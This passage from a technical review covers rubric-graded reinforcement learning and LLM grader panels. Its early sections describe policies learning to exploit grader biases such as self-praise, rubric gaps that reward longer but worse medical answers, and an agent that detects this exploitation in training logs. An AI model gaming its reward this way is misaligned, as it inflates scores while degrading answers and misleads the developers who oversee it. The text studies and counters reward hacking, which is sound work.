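Within each task, the more strongly a feature was associated with good answers, the sooner the policy exploited it. This makes sense because training that rewards good answers also makes their incidental features more common, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. But with only three features per task, the pattern could be a coincidence, and it doesn't hold well across tasks. When the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0, the policy exploited the HealthBench wording much earlier than the VerInstruct layout, even though the wording had a lower odds ratio.

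Self-praise was still harmful despite its late discovery. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with no bonus. With the self-praise bonus it scored 36.1, lower than before training. The bonuses for wording and tone did less damage, with scores of 44.4 and 43.2. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares responses, the model that learned self-praise from VerInstruct scored 10.5, slightly above its original 10.3, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have missed the problem.

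Because the rest of the set-up stayed the same, the gap of 11.3 points on HealthBench is good evidence that a reward for self-praise can displace useful learning. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary graders have such a bias, or how strong the bias is. A bonus of 0.5 equals half of the rubric's total points, and the policy gets it however poor the answer is. An ordinary grader can't go above full marks, so a false claim gains little once a response meets most of the criteria. Its bias may also affect only some criteria, which makes the reward for exploiting it less reliable.

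The rubric grade also has some bias, since a language model assigns it. Two of the researchers scored a small sample by hand, and their scores differed from the grader's by 0.095 on average. Evidence that natural bias can do serious harm has to come from runs with ordinary graders. In one such run, Wang, Shi and colleagues saw the score fall from 0.830 to 0.404 on regrading.

CHERRL can also be used to test automatic detection, because the researchers know roughly when exploitation began. They built an agent that reads a training log, compares early responses with late ones and runs its own counts. Its best version detected exploitation in all six runs, for about five cents per run, and its estimate of when exploitation began was never more than six steps outside the plausible range. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six. All six logs contained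 exploitation, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Rubric Dropout

A policy can rely on a trick more easily if the same criteria earn points at every training step. For example, a tidy bulleted summary may satisfy "well organised" on thousands of prompts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by leaving a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward, reselected at every step. The grader still judges the whole rubric, so the method adds no grading calls.

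The same criteria have to be removed for every response to a prompt. If one response were graded without the hardest criteria and another without the easiest, their rewards would differ for reasons unrelated to quality, and GRPO's formula would not remove the difference. When the same criteria are removed, the total weight of the remaining ones is the same for the whole group and cancels in the formula.

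The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to questions from two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. Without dropout, the medical score of the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The science score fell by more than 20 points from its peak. By then, the science responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

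The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Policy size | Medicine: no dropout | Medicine: 30% | Medicine: 50% | Science: no dropout | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

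The gains in medicine are small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues twice ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, no better than without dropout. Almost every other figure comes from a single run. The science results are more convincing, because five of the six gains are above 2.3 points and the two for the largest model are above 6.

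Dropout slowed the decline more than it raised the peak. With 50% dropout, the largest model's best medical score was 31.5%, barely above the 31.2% it reached without dropout. Its science score still fell 16.4 points after the peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who can periodically check the policy with a stronger grader could get much of the benefit by stopping training at the peak. Dropout is more useful when such checks aren't possible, or when training has to continue for other reasons.

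Rubrics often state one requirement in several ways, which makes randomly dropping criteria less effective. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together. This raised scores late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout, although the 2.8 is relative to the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter medical runs.

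Removing 60% of the criteria in medicine made the policy slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Keeping all the criteria but giving more weight to those that best separated the responses also lowered the late score, from 28.2 to 27.0, possibly because those are the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

### When accurate grading still rewards worse answers

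Better grading can't fix a reward that leaves out part of what makes an answer good. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy they had trained against GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader. The three reference models compared its responses to 500 prompts with those of the original model, before that training. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when grading against the rubrics, but chose the original on 78.4% when comparing the responses without a rubric.

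The ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model did worse.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and only about 9% was on criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, which gave it more chances to include what the rubric lists but also more chances to be wrong. The share of points earned for including content rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share earned for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

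The comparison without a rubric favored short, accurate answers. The models were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short accurate response to a longer one with several mistakes. They also had to score conciseness as one of five qualities before giving the overall rating. No doctors took part, so it isn't certain that patients or clinicians would prefer the original model's answers. On HealthBench conversations the difference was much smaller, with overall ratings of 4.64 for the original model and 4.41 for the trained one. Better grading reduced the problem. In a similar comparison using GPT-5.4 alone, the overall medical rating fell by 2.26 points for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 for the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B.

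*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found the same reversal in a separate experiment in medicine. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade the results. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria, which physicians wrote to test whether a response makes the right decision for the user. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria. One of them requires that a referral not be buried in a long text.

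The effect depended on the subject. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers on about 66% of prompts, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so on about 94%. Both preferred the trained models in creative writing and dialogue, but they disagreed about science. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) describes a related pattern within rubrics, where scores on some qualities fall as the total rises.

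*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up rubric points, which lets a response make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases to see how each change affected the reward. Mentioning a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Length alone doesn't seem to be the cause, since cutting the trained model's answers by 42% didn't change their score on the consensus criteria.

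One remedy is to look for gaps in the rubric before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write bad responses that earn full marks and another to revise the rubric until it catches them. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and a rubric that checks only the capital misses the mistake. Policies trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics.

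*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of them. Each group also has a condition that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the consensus criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still below the 54.1 the model scored before any training.

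## Combining graders and correcting their scores

A developer who can't find an accurate enough grader can have several graders vote on each criterion, or have people label a sample of verdicts and use the labels to correct the average score. Of the two, only voting changes individual verdicts, so it can improve a training reward as well as a benchmark.

Suppose three graders are each right on 80% of verdicts and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the second and third graders add cost without improving accuracy.

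Voting can also make grading less accurate. If a badly worded criterion causes each grader to err 60% of the time, one grader is right 40% of the time, but the majority of three independent graders is right only 35.2% of the time.

### Graders that share mistakes

The correlation between two graders' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the graders err on exactly the same items. For n graders whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

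effective number of graders = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

This is the number of independent graders whose average error rate would vary as little from sample to sample as the actual panel's does. It doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine graders worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similarly correlated graders could not raise this number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

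The nine-grader panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items. If the graders' errors had been independent, it would have been right on about 94%. The best single grader scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine graders agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Panels might look better elsewhere, because a third of this study's items came from the group that divided people most, and because Kohli identified the best grader after seeing the results, which a developer choosing one in advance can't do.

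Newer and more accurate models don't seem to have more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models' average accuracy was 92%. If their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, even though the models come from three different companies. Adding weaker open models to a panel of leading models roughly doubled the effective number of graders, to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time.

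Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels. If three independent graders each err 5% of the time and 4% of the labels are wrong, all three will usually be marked wrong together on the mislabeled items, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of about 0.40. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested ten weaker graders that erred more than a third of the time, and wrong labels affect the correlation much more when graders rarely err.

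Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are when each grader's verdict is counted as a separate observation, so that ten graders judging 100 items give 1,000 observations. In up to 28% of the samples that Hossain and colleagues drew, counting this way produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each item once.

### A different kind of grader, the same errors

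Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a grader built differently would make different mistakes, using 5,003 human-labelled verdicts from seven benchmarks in September and October 2026. They compared three language models with Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation, and with Perplexity's Decider, a similar system. The table shows accuracy on the two benchmarks made up entirely of met-or-not-met criteria. HealthBench's labels are majority verdicts from physicians, and the chemistry labels come from teaching assistants.

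| Grader | HealthBench | Chemistry answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| Decider | 75.4% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.4% | 79.2% |
| Majority of the three language models | 77.4% | 78.2% |

On HealthBench, the majority vote of the three language models was right 77.4% of the time. It would have been right about 85% of the time if the models had erred independently. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone was right slightly more often than the majority, though with 406 verdicts that difference could be chance. No panel in the study was significantly more accurate than its best member.

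The other sets mostly used graded scales, such as five levels of grammar in a learner's essay. On all seven of these sets, the graders agreed with one another more than with people. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each set, 84 in all, and checked how the three language models judged the same items. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time. On other items with the same criterion and human label, they gave that wrong answer 50.3% of the time, which the researchers used as an estimate of how often the models would match Jev by chance.

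Human raters were also divided on 62 of the 72 errors that have individual ratings, out of 84 in total, so the labels may be doubtful. Doubtful labels are a harder explanation to apply to the HealthBench results. The physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident errors examined there, and the language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, when chance would have produced about 10. They repeated the Decider's confident errors on HealthBench less, 16 times when chance would have produced about 9.

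The human raters may have known conventions that the rubric left out, which could explain the results on the graded scales. Trained essay raters, for instance, learn how many mistakes are normal at each level, while the models had only the written descriptions. A panel of models can't apply a convention that none of them has learned. Adding such conventions to the rubric might help, but Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test this.

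The researchers tested passing doubtful cases to a second grader. Jev judged every item. They kept its confident verdicts and had a language model judge the rest. This is more accurate than using the language model alone only if Jev's confident verdicts are right where the language model would be wrong, which was rare. On HealthBench, the combination was 1.5 points more accurate than the best single grader when the researchers set the confidence threshold on half of the data and tested it on the other half. It was less accurate than the best single grader on six of the nine sets. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the largest gain with any of the three language models was 2.7 points.

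The savings were much larger. On HealthBench, the combination nearly matched Gemini 3.8 Flash at about 16% of its cost. Passing doubtful cases on is therefore mainly a way to cut grading costs.

### Asking the same grader again

Another way to form a panel is to run one grader several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) tested this with several models that chose the better of two responses. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If its votes had been independent, adding more would have slightly lowered its accuracy, because it was right less than half the time. Errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 across repeated runs of the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 across those of the MiniMax models.

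Yang and colleagues also predicted each panel's accuracy in two ways. Treating the votes as independent gave predictions that were typically off by 8 to 9 points. Accounting for some items being much harder than others, so that a grader votes the same way on an item almost every time, reduced the error to less than 1 point. They estimated the correlation between votes from the same votes whose result they were predicting, so the close match confirms the explanation but isn't a forecast. Panels of models from different families were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

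*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (June 2026) is a closer match to criterion grading. It ran GPT-OSS-120B nine times on rubrics for AI coding agents. The grader was usually right on 80.2% of the criteria, and combining seven votes raised its accuracy on them to 99.6%. It was usually wrong on the other 19.8%, where accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven. The same nine runs determined which group each criterion belonged to, so the contrast is partly built in. It still illustrates why repetition stops helping, since voting removes a grader's random errors but makes its consistent ones more frequent.

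Repeating the grading is more useful if something irrelevant changes between runs. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that graders using a five-level scale favour levels listed in certain positions, such as first or last. Shuffling the order of the levels between runs and averaging the scores improved agreement with people, mainly for the graders with the strongest bias. For the graders that benefited, three runs gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten runs gave, and five runs gave about 85%.

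### Majority, unanimity and veto

Unanimity and minority veto are alternatives to majority vote. Under unanimity, a criterion counts as met only if every grader accepts it. A minority veto is less strict than unanimity and rejects a criterion once a set number of graders reject it. The table gives the results for five hypothetical graders that err independently, each accepting 97% of met criteria and 30% of unmet ones.

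| Rule | Met criteria accepted | Unmet criteria accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 97.0% | 30.0% |
| Majority of five | over 99.9% | 16.3% |
| Two rejections are a veto | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| Unanimity | 85.9% | 0.2% |

Requiring every grader to agree that a criterion is met almost eliminates false positives but rejects one in seven of the criteria that a response meets. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) found the same trade-off when committees of up to six models reviewed code. Each extra model made false acceptances rarer but could also block a correct answer.

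The veto works well here because these graders are lenient, which makes their rejections more informative than their acceptances. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the criterion is met by 0.97 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, and a rejection divides them by 0.70 ÷ 0.03, or about 23. If the odds start even, two acceptances and one rejection leave only a 31% chance that the criterion is met, even though most of the graders accepted. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) proposes weighting votes by each grader's known error rates in this way. With strict graders, acceptances would be more informative than rejections.

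A developer who wants to prevent undeserved points should award a positive criterion only when several graders accept it, but penalize a fault when just one or two graders find it. If a fault counted only when every grader found it, one careless grader could cancel the penalty.

Real graders gain much less from a veto than the table suggests. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Models had also written the feedback, and people had labelled what six of them wrote. Most of the graders, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, accepted more than 96% of valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so graders could miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy.

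When Jain and colleagues combined the 14 graders by majority vote, the panel rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. Letting any four graders veto a comment raised this to only 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. About a quarter of the invalid comments got past every grader, so no voting rule could have caught them. The researchers needed human labels to find that four vetoes worked best.

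Missing verdicts affected the majority rule more than the veto rule. About 10% of the verdicts were unusable, often because a grader had not copied the comment correctly. The majority rule required eight acceptances out of 14, so it in effect treated every missing verdict as a rejection. Its worst error in estimating a model's share of valid comments was 14.8 points, and repairing most of the missing verdicts cut this to 4.8. The repairs hardly changed the veto rule's results, since it counts only actual rejections.

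In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), three models checked claims against evidence that pointed both ways. The panel wrongly picked a side in 27 cases with all three votes available. In 13, the majority outvoted a model that hadn't picked a side, so a veto could have prevented the error. In the other 14, all three models made the same mistake.

The size of a panel's majority helps to decide which verdicts a person should check. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a seven-model panel judging whether code was correct rejected 33.7% of correct programs when the vote was close and 7.5% when it wasn't. But it accepted 39.1% of incorrect programs when the vote wasn't close, so reviewers who checked only close votes would miss many errors.

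A panel can also reduce bias towards one model family, though the five-family panel described earlier removed only part of GPT-5's self-preference. Choosing graders and a voting rule still requires some trusted labels, which can also help correct the final score.

### Correcting the average with human labels

The formula given earlier for a benchmark's observed pass rate can be turned round to recover the true one. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

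observed rate = false positive rate + true rate × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders. People label a sample of verdicts, and the developer uses the labels to calculate how often the grader accepts met criteria and how often it accepts unmet ones. If those rates are 97% and 30%, and the observed pass rate is 56.8%, the true pass rate is (0.568 − 0.30) ÷ (0.97 − 0.30) = 40%.

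The formula applies to the share of criteria met. For a weighted score, a developer would also have to weight the two error rates by points and reverse the verdicts on negative criteria. The result is an average, so it doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. It doesn't help with GRPO training, because GRPO's formula cancels any correction applied equally to a whole group.

Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version that estimates the error rates of all 14 graders together with the pass rates of all the models they judged. Using human labels for five models, it predicted the pass rate of a sixth with an average error of 1.2 points. But five of the six models had true pass rates between 92.8% and 95.4%, so guessing the average of the other five would have given an average error of about 2.3 points. With no human labels, the method's errors reached 15.8 points.

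### When error rates differ between models

Both methods assume that a grader's error rates are the same for every model it judges. Self-preference breaks this assumption. Suppose the grader in the example judges its own responses, which also truly meet 40% of the criteria, and it accepts 45% of the unmet criteria instead of 30%. It reports a pass rate of 0.97 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 65.8%. If the developer corrects this using the 30% measured on other models, the result is (0.658 − 0.30) ÷ 0.67 = 53.4%, which is still above the true 40%.

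The correction removes the ordinary leniency but enlarges the self-preference. Because the formula divides by 0.67, the lead of the grader's own model over another model with the same true rate grows from 9.0 points to 13.4. A rival that truly meets 50% of the criteria would rank below the grader's own model, which truly meets 40%. With the correct false positive rate for the grader's own model, 0.45, the formula gives the true rate: (0.658 − 0.45) ÷ (0.97 − 0.45) = 40%.

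*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which this kind of correction made a comparison much worse. Mistral Large judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

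Mistral Large belongs to neither model's family, so self-preference can't explain this. It was much worse at judging Gemma's answers: the gap between its true and false positive rates was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. The formula divides by this gap, so when the gap is close to zero, small errors in the estimated rates cause large errors in the corrected score. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

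A shared correction can also mislead when the judge's error rates look similar for both models. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and Fiedler found no clear difference in how well Mistral Large judged them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

Training a policy can also change the grader's error rates, even if the model keeps the same name. Suppose the grader's false positive rate is 30% before training, and the policy then learns to claim that it meets the criteria, which raises the rate to 45%. If the true pass rate stays at 40%, a developer who reuses the old labels will wrongly report that it rose to 53.4%. The numbers match those in the self-preference example because in both cases the labelled sample does not represent the responses being graded.

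Human auditors therefore need to label a sample of responses from each model being compared, and a new sample after each substantial round of training. Requiring graders to quote evidence speeds up this work but doesn't replace it. Switching to a new grader takes less work, because the new grader can judge responses people have already labelled.

### How many labels an audit needs

If each model needs its own labels, the simplest method is to ignore the grader and report the human pass rate for the sample. A third method starts with that human rate and uses the grader to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample:

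estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate in the sample)

The number λ controls how much the grader's scores affect the estimate, and it falls towards zero if the grader is poor. For the grader in the example, the best value is about 0.66. If people accept 42% of the sampled criteria, and the grader accepts 58% of that sample but 56.8% overall, the estimate is 42 − 0.66 × (58 − 56.8) = 41.2%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. In Fiedler's biology test, a version of it was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, though its estimate of the lead, about 15 points, was too high.

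The table shows roughly how many labelled verdicts each method needs for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 points. The calculation uses the same hypothetical grader and a true rate of 40%, and assumes that the grader has judged a very large number of other responses.

| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 370 |
| Correction formula, random sample | 470 |
| Correction formula, four unmet criteria for each met one | 400 |
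| Human rate adjusted by the grader | 210 |

For a single model, the correction formula needs more labels than human grading alone. It saves work only when several models share labels, and sharing is unsafe unless their error rates match. The adjusted human rate needs 44% fewer labels than human grading, but the sample must be drawn at random from that model's verdicts.

Lee and colleagues give a lower figure for the correction formula, about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide. In that example the observed rate equals the false positive rate, so the estimated true rate is zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. They also recommend a small pilot sample to decide how many met and unmet cases to label. For a lenient grader, unmet cases are more useful to label because the false positive rate is less certain than the true positive rate. Finding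 enough unmet cases can take extra work, because people have to judge the criteria before anyone knows which are unmet.

Correcting scores with very few labelled cases can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended products exist in a catalogue. One dataset had only three labelled cases of products that didn't, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset came out below zero. Reporting them as zero would hide that the correction had failed.

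The counts in the table also assume that verdicts are independent, but verdicts on the same response tend to be wrong together. The formula for the effective number of graders applies here too. If people label ten criteria per response and the relevant errors have a correlation of 0.2, the audit needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many labels, or nearly 600 instead of 210. Labelling only two or three criteria per response, across more responses, gives more information for the same number of labels, but the experts have to read more responses.

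Comparing models takes even more labels. If an audit uses separate samples to measure each of two models' scores to within 5 points, it measures the difference between them only to within about 7 points, so a 4-point lead would be too small to report as a real difference.

These intervals cover sampling error but not disagreement about the standard. In Afrasyab's study, the target for a correction would be a pass rate of either 52% or 70%, depending on which clinician supplied the labels. Labelling more replies would narrow the interval around either figure but wouldn't reduce the gap between them.
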